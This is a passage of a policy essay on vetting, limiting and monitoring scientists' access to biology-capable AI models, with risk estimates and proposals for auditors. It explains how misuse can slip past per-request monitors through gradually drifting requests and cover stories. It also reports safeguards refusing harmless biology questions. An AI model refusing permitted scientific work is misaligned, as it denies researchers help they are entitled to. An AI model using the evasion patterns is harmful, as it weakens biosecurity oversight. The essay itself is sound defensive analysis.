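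Excluding these scientists also harms everyone else. Laboratories near where an outbreak starts are often the first to study it, and faster work there could save lives far away.

Weaker checks for some countries, even if meant to help poorer ones, would weaken the whole tier, because attackers can apply from wherever the checks are easiest to pass. A state could, for example, set up a small institute in a country where a letter on headed paper is enough.

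A better approach is to require the same level of confidence everywhere but accept different kinds of evidence. If Kenyan records are insufficient, a university that has worked with the laboratory for years could vouch for named people there, or someone could visit. At an assumed £5,000 a visit, 1% of the £200 million promised to the British laboratory would pay for 400 visits, although most of that promise is not in cash. Visits establish that a laboratory and its staff are real and let the staff explain their work, but they reveal much less about anyone's intentions.

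Companies could also borrow a rule that laboratories use for people who have no clearance yet. Canada lets such a person into a restricted area if someone with a clearance stays in the room and watches her. Each escort can watch only one visitor at a time. Australia has a similar rule for its most dangerous agents. Mutua could do the same for a former colleague in Nairobi by reading his requests before they reach the model and the answers before they reach him.

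Supervised access would take a lot of the supervisor's time and make the supervised scientist's research depend on a scientist in a richer country, so it would suit a short project or a trial period better than a permanent arrangement. Canada denies supervised entry to anyone whose clearance it has refused or revoked, unless it has since issued a new one. A company should copy this condition, so that a scientist it has turned down can't get access under someone else's supervision.

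## Limiting and monitoring use after admission

An AI company that cannot check a scientist's police record in another country can still control what the scientist does with an approved account. It can limit the account in advance, monitor its use, and close it if something looks wrong. These controls work the same way in Nairobi and Toronto, and they offer some protection even if the company has misjudged the scientist.

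OpenAI relies heavily on after-the-fact monitoring for its life-science model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and does not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI looks for other misuse after the user has the answer. This may be soon enough to stop a project that takes months, but the company cannot take back what the user has learned.

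The table lists eight controls and the people they mainly work against: impostors, insiders, and outsiders who steal or direct an honest scientist's access.

| Control | Works mainly against | Cost to an honest laboratory | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a stated project | Thieves, and insiders who leave the project | Amendments when research changes | Vague descriptions and cover stories |
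| Opening only the subjects it needs | Thieves and insiders | Interruptions when work crosses subjects | Misuse within an open subject |
| Setting an end date | Anyone using an account its owner no longer needs | Renewal paperwork | Renewals that nobody reads |
| Requiring managed devices | Thieves | No work on personal computers | Misuse by the device's own user |
| Keeping logs | All three, after the event | Exposure of unpublished research | Records that nobody reads, or that expire too soon |
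| Comparing use with the approved purpose | Thieves and insiders | Questions about changes of direction | Misuse that fits the description |
| Requiring a second person | Thieves and lone insiders | Delays and a colleague's time | Careless approval, or two people conspiring |
| Suspending, investigating and reporting | All three | Lost time after a false alarm | Late or concealed reports |

### Limits set in advance

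Suppose Brandt's institute asks for a year's access so that she can make her weakened vaccine strain last longer in storage. A useful application would name the strain, the kinds of work, the people involved and the project's end date. If it said only "virology research", a reviewer would have nothing to compare her requests with.

The same description can determine which subjects to open. Storage work needs virology but probably not molecular design.

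OpenAI's terms for biology access require customers to report material changes to their application, and make failure to do so a material breach of contract. This gives the institute a good reason to keep the description current. It also makes an honest oversight risky, so the company should make amendments easy and respond to them quickly.

The terms set no end date for access. If a company has 10,000 approved accounts and a tenth of the projects behind them finish each year, about 1,000 accounts will be unnecessary after one year. An expiry date closes them automatically. To avoid interrupting an experiment, the company could warn Brandt a month before her account expires and let her keep her files.

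A managed device is a computer that the institute owns, configures and can lock remotely. If Brandt's account works only on such devices, a thief needs more than her password. Anthropic has a much stricter arrangement for US government users with security clearances, who reach Claude through isolated networks at approved locations. Anthropic does not require classifiers under that arrangement. Few universities could afford anything similar, and Brandt would no longer be able to work from her own laptop.

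Software access keys need separate attention because a program can use them without a person signing in. Anthropic pays outside firms to search hidden parts of the internet for leaked keys, particularly those of organisations with exemptions from its classifiers. This can uncover a theft the organisation has not noticed, but only if someone offers or discusses the key where the firms search.

OpenAI also tells members of its security programme to reserve a workspace for internal security work, separate from any product they offer to customers. In biology, reserving a workspace for one project would make unrelated requests easier to notice.

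### Who vets the people an administrator adds

These limits depend on an accurate list of users, but the AI company often does not compile that list itself. Under delegated administration, the company approves an institution or a lead scientist, who then adds other users.

For GPT-Rosalind, a verified member of the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms. The administrator then lists the approved users by email address and turns on the model for them. OpenAI's instructions do not specify who must vet each person or how, so the institution decides. Its standard could range from a full background check to a supervisor's good opinion.

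In OpenAI's plan for US academic laboratories, the principal investigator or a designated lab lead controls access. An investigator adding a student who arrived last week may have read his references and can judge whether he understands virology. But she cannot search criminal records, and she has an incentive to give him access because she wants the work done.

In November 2025 Anthropic stopped giving large organisations exemptions for all their staff and limited them to individual employees who can show a need. It still reviews security at the level of the organisation, so it relies on the employer to know whether each person is trustworthy. In February 2026 exemptions covered only a few hundred people, excluding the government product and one life-science company that was allowed up to 10,000. That company's staff checks could therefore matter more than all of Anthropic's vetting of the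 others.

Administrators can also leave access in place by mistake. In some OpenAI workspaces a person may have several roles, and turning off a permission in one role does not remove it from another. An institute could take Brandt out of its Rosalind group and wrongly believe it had ended her access. OpenAI tells administrators to review every role, but a single list of everyone who can currently use the model would be safer.

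A company can let administrators add people and still check more itself. It could keep each new person on ordinary access until it has verified their identity. It could also require a second official to confirm every addition, so that no administrator could add an accomplice alone. OpenAI's biology terms already list separation of duties for privileged roles as an example of a basic insider control. Both measures would make new students wait a little longer for trusted access.

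Relying on institutions excludes scientists whose employers have not joined. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described virologist in Taiwan complained that the model would not answer their questions and that their university had no institutional account. The post is unverified, but an honest scientist could easily be in this position.

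### What the companies record and publish

A log can show who asked what, when and from where, and how the model answered. A company can also use it to connect requests that look harmless separately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* warns that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over several accounts and sessions, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar point about separate interactions.

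The companies describe what they can do to limit and monitor use in more detail than what they actually do. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the retention rules for Mythos, while OpenAI's biology documents mostly cover review and revocation.

| Topic | What the companies publish | What these documents omit |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Anthropic deletes Mythos conversations after at least 30 days, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them | Any retention period for OpenAI's biology tiers |
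| Offline monitoring | Both companies use automated checks | How often these checks miss misuse or flag innocent work |
| Account review | OpenAI uses account-level signals, information from customers and, where available, specialists | How many vetted accounts a person has reviewed |
| Revocation | OpenAI can narrow, suspend or revoke access | How many vetted users have lost access, and why |

Offline monitoring means examining conversations after the model has answered. It can be more accurate than a live classifier, which has to work quickly and use little compute. In February, Anthropic reported giving offline monitoring less emphasis because the results had not given it enough to act on. But the company had discussed it mainly as a way to find jailbreaks, and separately described ongoing monitoring of trusted customers. By default, automated systems now review the conversations it retains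 from Mythos. None of this shows how closely anyone monitors vetted scientists. Later checks matter more for them because fewer live blocks apply.

Keeping conversations for thirty days may be enough to investigate a stolen login, but that is short compared with a research project. If Brandt's questions change gradually over six months and nothing triggers an investigation, Anthropic may have only the last month of conversations to read. It could delete the conversations on schedule but keep a short monthly summary of the subjects she asked about until the project ended. The summaries would reveal much less about an unpublished vaccine than the conversations.

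OpenAI monitors Rosalind's Discovery tier more strictly than its Research tier, which is reasonable if the extra review for the Research tier works. But an insider who passes that review gets a more capable model and lighter monitoring.

### A project that changes direction

OpenAI monitors Rosalind for use that is "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose". Suppose Brandt, whose approved project is about storing a weakened vaccine strain, makes these requests over six months.

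| Month | Request | Possible innocent reason | Fit with the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse how well samples survived in storage | The approved work | Close |
| 2 | Summarise papers comparing the weakened strain with the original virus | Background for an article | Reasonable |
| 3 | Interpret new results on the original virus | A comparison group | Doubtful |
| 4 | Explain why some vaccinated people still fall ill | Ideas for a better vaccine | Weak |
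| 5 | Draft a budget for an animal study | A new grant application | None |
| 6 | Write a progress report that omits the work on the original virus | A separate project with its own report | Conflicts with the log |

A virologist might routinely make any of these requests, and a classifier that checked each one separately would be unlikely to flag it. Together, the requests shift the work from the weakened strain to the original virus, then leave the work on the original virus out of the official account.

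The reviewer still doesn't know what Brandt intends, so the next step is to ask the person who oversees access at the institute whether the project has changed. If the institute approved a new study in the third month and forgot to tell OpenAI, it can amend the application and Brandt can continue. If its safety committee has never heard of the work, OpenAI should pause her fuller access while the institute examines her notebooks and purchases, which OpenAI cannot see. OpenAI and the institute should also check whether Brandt made the requests herself.

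If 2% of 10,000 accounts changed direction like this each month, the company would have 200 to review. At an hour each, that would be a little more than one full-time job. Almost all of these scientists would probably be following an interesting result, so the company's questions need to be polite and quick to answer.

Like the project limit itself, this comparison does little against a laboratory whose approved project is a cover story.

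### Confidential drug research

A drug company may not want outsiders to read the conversations that would reveal such a change, because they could contain unpublished compounds, trial results or patent plans. Some companies must also follow rules on who may see particular records, such as drug-safety reports. An AI company that does its own drug research, as Anthropic does, could also be a competitor.

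Many businesses therefore want zero data retention, under which the AI company does not keep questions or answers after processing them. Anthropic has temporarily offered this to eligible customers for Fable, but not for Mythos. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically include zero retention, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for it.

Anthropic's proposed compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, and send warnings directly to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

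The customer's reviewers understand the research and may already have permission to see it, so they can clear up false alarms quickly. But this arrangement is weak when the institution is directing the misuse, because the warning goes to the people responsible. It could also fail if the insider is the reviewer, as Peter Williams might have been at Trenchant.

OpenAI has been testing a different method called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying questions or answers. OpenAI could then learn of a problem even if the customer didn't report it. But the signal alone would not show whether Brandt had a good explanation, so OpenAI would have to ask the customer or act on very little evidence.

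An independent body could review flagged conversations that the customer does not want the AI company to see. Its scientists, bound by confidentiality, would compare the conversations with the approved project and tell the company only whether to continue access, suspend it or ask questions. This would offer the best protection against a dishonest institution, if the institution could not delete the records first. It would cost money and take time, and in a small field it might be hard to find experts who do not work for a rival.

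### A second person for the most sensitive requests

For a few requests, a review after the answer is too late, so the company could hold the answer until a named colleague approves the request. An insider could then no longer act alone, and a thief would have to deceive two people. OpenAI does not require this in its biology terms.

The approvers' workload depends on how many requests need approval. Suppose a laboratory has 20 users who each make 50 requests a week, and each review takes ten minutes. If one request in 200 needs approval, the approvers will spend 50 minutes a week on reviews. If one in ten needs approval, they will spend nearly 17 hours, and will probably start approving requests without reading them.

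The approver should understand the subject and work outside the user's group, because a student can hardly refuse a professor. They should also see the project description and the user's recent requests, since Brandt's question in the third month looks harmless by itself. When a model works alone for hours, the approver could review its initial plan and any major changes, so that the work doesn't stop at every step.

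Two people who conspire can defeat this control, and so can an institution that orders both of them to do the work. For the most sensitive subjects, the AI company could choose the approver from another institution, although few drug companies would accept that.

### Suspending access and reporting misuse

OpenAI's biology terms let it take any action it considers necessary for safety, including suspending access without a refund. For Rosalind, OpenAI also lists milder steps, such as extra monitoring, requests for information and narrower access. These are useful because most warnings will be false alarms.

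If the evidence is serious but incomplete, the company can return Brandt's account to ordinary access, which lets her continue much of her work. It should save the relevant records before they expire and question someone at the institute who is not involved. It should also set a date for a decision, because an open-ended pause can harm an innocent scientist almost as much as a ban.

The institute must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it finds any violation of the terms or suspects misuse. This is fast enough to limit the damage from many stolen logins. But an institution may hide what it knows, as Mitsuru Suzuki's hospital did to protect its university's reputation.

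The terms do not require OpenAI, in turn, to tell the institute, a government or another AI company what it discovers. Companies can report voluntarily, as Anthropic did after banning the accounts in the chikungunya case. A written policy would make their response more predictable. Companies should normally report a stolen login to the institute first, so that it can secure the scientist's other accounts. They should report strong evidence of weapons work directly to the authorities, particularly if someone at the institute may have ordered the work.

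## Judging whether a tier is worth its risk

Project limits, monitoring and suspensions reduce a tier's risk but can't eliminate it, so a company still has to decide whether to open the tier at all. It can begin by multiplying three numbers:

*added attacks a year = users × yearly chance that a user attempts an attack × added chance of success*

The last number is the tier's marginal uplift, which is the increase in an attempt's probability of success. Suppose a tier has 20,000 users, 1 in 100,000 of them attempts an attack each year, and fuller access raises an attempt's chance of success by 5 percentage points, from 10% to 15%. The expected number of extra successful attacks is 20,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century. If only one user in a million attempts an attack each year, the expected number falls to 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years.

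The formula assumes that the tier doesn't change how many people try. If the model's confident plans raised attempts from 1 to 1.2 in 100,000, the company would have to count the full 15% chance of success for each new attempt. The total would then be 0.016 a year.

### Which number matters most

A tenfold error in any of the three numbers changes the answer tenfold, so the number with the largest possible error matters most. The table varies one number at a time. The ranges are illustrative except for the figure of 1 in 59,000, which is the upper limit derived from the select-agent laboratories if nobody approved to work there has ever attacked.

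| Number | Low | High | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.0025 to 0.025 |
| Yearly chance of an attempt | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 59,000 | 0.0001 to 0.017 |
| Added chance of success | 0.5 points | 20 points | 0.001 to 0.04 |

The chance of an attempt is the least certain factor, and more research is unlikely to reduce that uncertainty soon. A company can learn more about the added chance of success by running laboratory trials with trained scientists. It would have to repeat these trials because newer models keep scoring higher on biological tasks, as SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows.

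Severity matters as much as frequency. Suppose that 99 in 100 successful attacks kill ten people and the other one kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, nearly all of them from the rare case. At 0.01 successful attacks a year, the tier would cause about 100 deaths a year on average, even though the largest kind of attack would happen only about once in 10,000 years.

A company should therefore calculate the risk of mass-casualty attacks separately. People like Diane Thompson, who poisoned her co-workers, need no help from a model, so a tier adds little to the risk of that kind of crime. Far fewer people attempt mass murder, but a model might help them more.

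### How far controls could lower the risk

Suppose the 0.01 describes a tier with almost no controls. Nobody has measured how well the controls work, so the effects in this table are guesses.

| Control | Assumed effect | Added attacks a year with this control alone |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts that nobody needs | 10% fewer users | 0.009 |
| Checks at entry | Keep out 20% of attackers | 0.008 |
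| Monitoring use | Stops 30% of attempts in time | 0.007 |
| Opening only the subjects needed | Halves the added chance of success | 0.005 |
| A second person for sensitive requests | Stops 60% of attempts | 0.004 |

If the controls worked independently, all five would reduce the figure tenfold, to 0.001. But a laboratory whose managers direct the misuse could defeat most of them at once. If a fifth of attempts came from such laboratories and no control affected them, the total would be 0.0028, with more than two-thirds of it coming from those laboratories. Beyond some point, a company gains more by examining institutions than by adding checks on individual scientists.

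### What the tier has to achieve

The benefits should also include only what scientists gain beyond the public model. Defensive work is the clearest candidate. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputers to design medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is applying the model to the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which has no licensed vaccine. These are plans and early uses, and nobody has yet counted how many lives, if any, they have saved.

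Drug development offers larger but slower gains. Reaching approval takes 10 to 15 years in the United States, and in April 2026 no drug designed entirely by AI had passed the final stage of trials, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. But even a small acceleration could save many lives. If a drug saves 12,000 lives a year, bringing it to patients a month earlier saves 1,000. A tier that did this once a decade would save 100 lives a year on average, enough to balance the 100 deaths in the severity example. If the worst attack killed ten million people instead of one million, the tier would have to save ten times as many lives to balance the risk.

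A tier can also improve security by making strict public safeguards tolerable. Anthropic could release Fable 5 sooner, by weeks or months, because it blocked almost all biology at first. It promised the affected scientists trusted access. Without that access, scientists and customers would press the company to loosen the blocks for everybody.

Suppose a public model has 100 million users, 1 in 10 million of them attempts an attack each year, and looser safeguards would raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Loosening the safeguards would then add 0.01 attacks a year, as many as the whole tier of 20,000 would add without controls. A tier that prevented this loosening could offset its own risk, but only if the scientists whom the public safeguards block can get into it.

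### Three options compared

A company could offer no tier, admit only staff of approved institutions, or admit any scientist who proves their identity and qualifications. Suppose opening access to individuals attracts ten times as many users as the institutional tier, and that attempts at misuse are twice as common among them because impostors can enter more easily and fewer colleagues are watching. Suppose also that the company can't require a second person, since many members work alone, and that a fifth of attempts still defeat every control.

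| Option | Users | Added attacks a year | Benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tier | 0 | 0 | None beyond the public model | Experts lose time or go elsewhere |
| Institution-only tier | 20,000 | 0.0028 | Fuller help for established laboratories | Excludes independent and poorly connected scientists |
| Broad individual access | 200,000 | 0.08 | Fuller help for almost any qualified scientist | Weak supervision |

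On these assumptions, each person added under broad access brings about three times as much risk as a member of the institutional tier. The added people would each need to achieve more to justify that risk, and many would have less need for the blocked subjects.

Instead of choosing between these two tiers, a company could keep the institutional tier and offer the other 180,000 people limited help that raises an attacker's chance of success by only one percentage point. The total would be about 0.017 attacks a year. Anthropic does something similar in computer security, where individuals can get only the lowest tier.

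The institutional tier looks best here because of the guesses made about it. Most of the tier's advantage would disappear if Brandt's employer supervised her no better than she would supervise herself.

### Scientists who use open models instead

Companies can't monitor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, but four leading open-weight models answered it. The molecular biologist who wrote the question graded Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro highest, at 85%, and the older Opus 5 at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test used one harmless question and one grader, so it doesn't show that open models match the best restricted ones on dangerous work.

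Many specialist tools are open too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the best-performing tools. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

These alternatives reduce both the risk and the benefit of a tier. If an attacker without an approved account could use an open model to raise the chance of success from 10% to 13%, an account that raised it to 15% would add only two percentage points. The result for 20,000 users without controls would then fall from 0.01 to 0.004. Honest scientists would also gain less from applying.

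Supporters of trusted access argue that a tier keeps scientists where somebody can see what they do. This argument is convincing for honest people who take too many risks, a group that Zhang and colleagues also worry about, but it is much weaker for attackers. An attacker who fears being caught can still choose the open model, and would use the monitored tier only if its answers were worth that risk.

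Controls outside the model work whichever model an attacker uses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have asked the US government to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, Hindustan Times reports. Congress has not yet passed such a law. If the law worked, it would make some attacks less likely to succeed, whether or not the attacker had an approved account, and so reduce a tier's risk without changing the tier.

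### What biosecurity groups propose

Biosecurity organisations mostly favour managed access, meaning that developers decide who may use a tool and on what terms. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) set out a detailed scheme for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, covering specialist tools that predict or design biological molecules and organisms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such tools can't detect a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the tools.

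| Risk of the tool | Who may download all of it | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The checks become stricter as the risk rises. For a low-risk download, an institutional email address may be enough. For a high-risk one, the developer would also verify Brandt's identity and place in the scientific community, look at her grant, and perhaps call a colleague who knows the project. Above the lowest level, the rules are looser for using a tool on the developer's computers than for downloading it, because the developer can monitor its own computers but can't recall a file once it's released.

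The scheme is practical, but a company can't use it to decide whether a tier is worth opening, because it gives no probabilities. It would also be expensive. Carter and Butchello note that small academic developers may lack the staff to check users, and suggest shared platforms that would do it for them. One of their interviewees said some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

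The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) has helped Microsoft set up a tiered access scheme for a study of how well DNA suppliers screen their orders. The scheme covers the study's data and tools, some of which could help a customer evade screening. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends combining limits on access with screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

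Several proposals also warn against restricting too much. Jaime Yassif, an adviser to NTI, wants managed access only for the most powerful models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use deliberately limited educational systems anonymously and reserve the most capable ones for vetted organisations. *BioTIER* (2026) would open some sensitive material to verified scientists under institutional oversight, but keep material on the most dangerous select agents restricted even for them. CEPI, which is building its own AI system for pandemic preparedness, wants to define objective criteria in advance so that responsible scientists anywhere can qualify.

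### Who should hold the keys

Developers argue that trusted access gets powerful tools to useful people sooner. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that trusted access lets the company release more capable systems to verified users while managing the risk. OpenAI also wants AI to give defenders an advantage over attackers, which they can't have if everybody receives the same model on the same day. Developers know their models best and can change a safeguard within days. But they profit from the users they admit, and they publish too little for outsiders to check their judgement.

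People who want AI regulation and people who fear it both object to private gatekeeping. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared these decisions to pollution limits, which governments set because nobody would let polluters set their own. An anonymous biologist, in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, thinks Anthropic makes strong claims about danger with little public evidence of biological competence, and could provoke harsh regulation that delays new treatments. Both want someone outside the company to test its claims, or at least want the evidence needed to test them. Some scientists accept the limits themselves, including James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, who called the blocks on public chatbots frustrating but right.

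Other critics say that vetting gives false assurance. When Anthropic exempted early users from its classifiers in 2025, it examined their organisations' legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security, none of which shows what a particular scientist intends. A check that catches few attackers can also increase risk if a company relaxes its restrictions because of it. Suppose that vetting keeps out 20% of attackers, and the company then opens more subjects, which raises what the AI adds to an attacker's chance of success from 5 to 7 percentage points. The risk would be 12% higher than with no vetting and the original subjects. This is a good reason not to treat a credential as proof of safety, but the check still has value, because the risk would have fallen by 20% if the company had opened no more subjects.

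### What an auditor should ask for

An outside auditor could test many of these claims. Anthropic has already let third parties examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for several risks outside biology and chemistry, according to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. An auditor of the tier would need the company's internal records as well as the model.

| Measure | What to request | What it could reveal |
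|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Users by subject, institution and country, with months of access | The number of users for the risk calculation |
| Denials | Reasons, appeals and reversals | Unfair rules, or a check that refuses almost nobody |
| Time to decision | The typical wait and the slowest tenth | Whether honest scientists are likely to give up |
| Wrongful suspensions | Suspensions later reversed, and how long they lasted | The cost of false alarms |
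| Test applications | Results of false and genuine applications | How well the entry check works |
| Incidents | Confirmed misuse, stolen logins and near misses, and who found each one | Whether the controls work after entry |

Test applications give the most direct evidence of whether impostors would be approved. The auditor could submit applications using invented scientists, borrowed credentials and a front laboratory, with the agreement of a senior person at the company who keeps the test secret from the reviewers. If 50 false applications all failed, the true success rate of such applications could still be as high as 6%. The auditor would need about 300 failures to show that it was below 1%. Genuine scientists from small or foreign institutions should apply as well, because a reviewer who refuses everyone would also reject every false application.

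The auditor should also measure how often approved scientists still run into blocks. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause some researchers a lot of friction. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) argues that a refusal rate alone is too coarse because it doesn't identify which part of the system changed the answer. Its tests couldn't rule out that the safeguards burdened 40 to 50% of comparable harmless requests. An auditor could send the same harmless questions through a public account and an approved one, and record whether the model, the classifier or another filter caused each difference.

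To interpret the incident numbers, the auditor should ask how many accounts staff reviewed, and plant harmless simulated misuse to see whether anyone notices.

Finally, the auditor should ask for the company's own estimate of added attacks, along with its date, the model it covers and the result that would lead the company to narrow or close the tier. If the company hasn't written down an estimate, it should do so before it admits more users.
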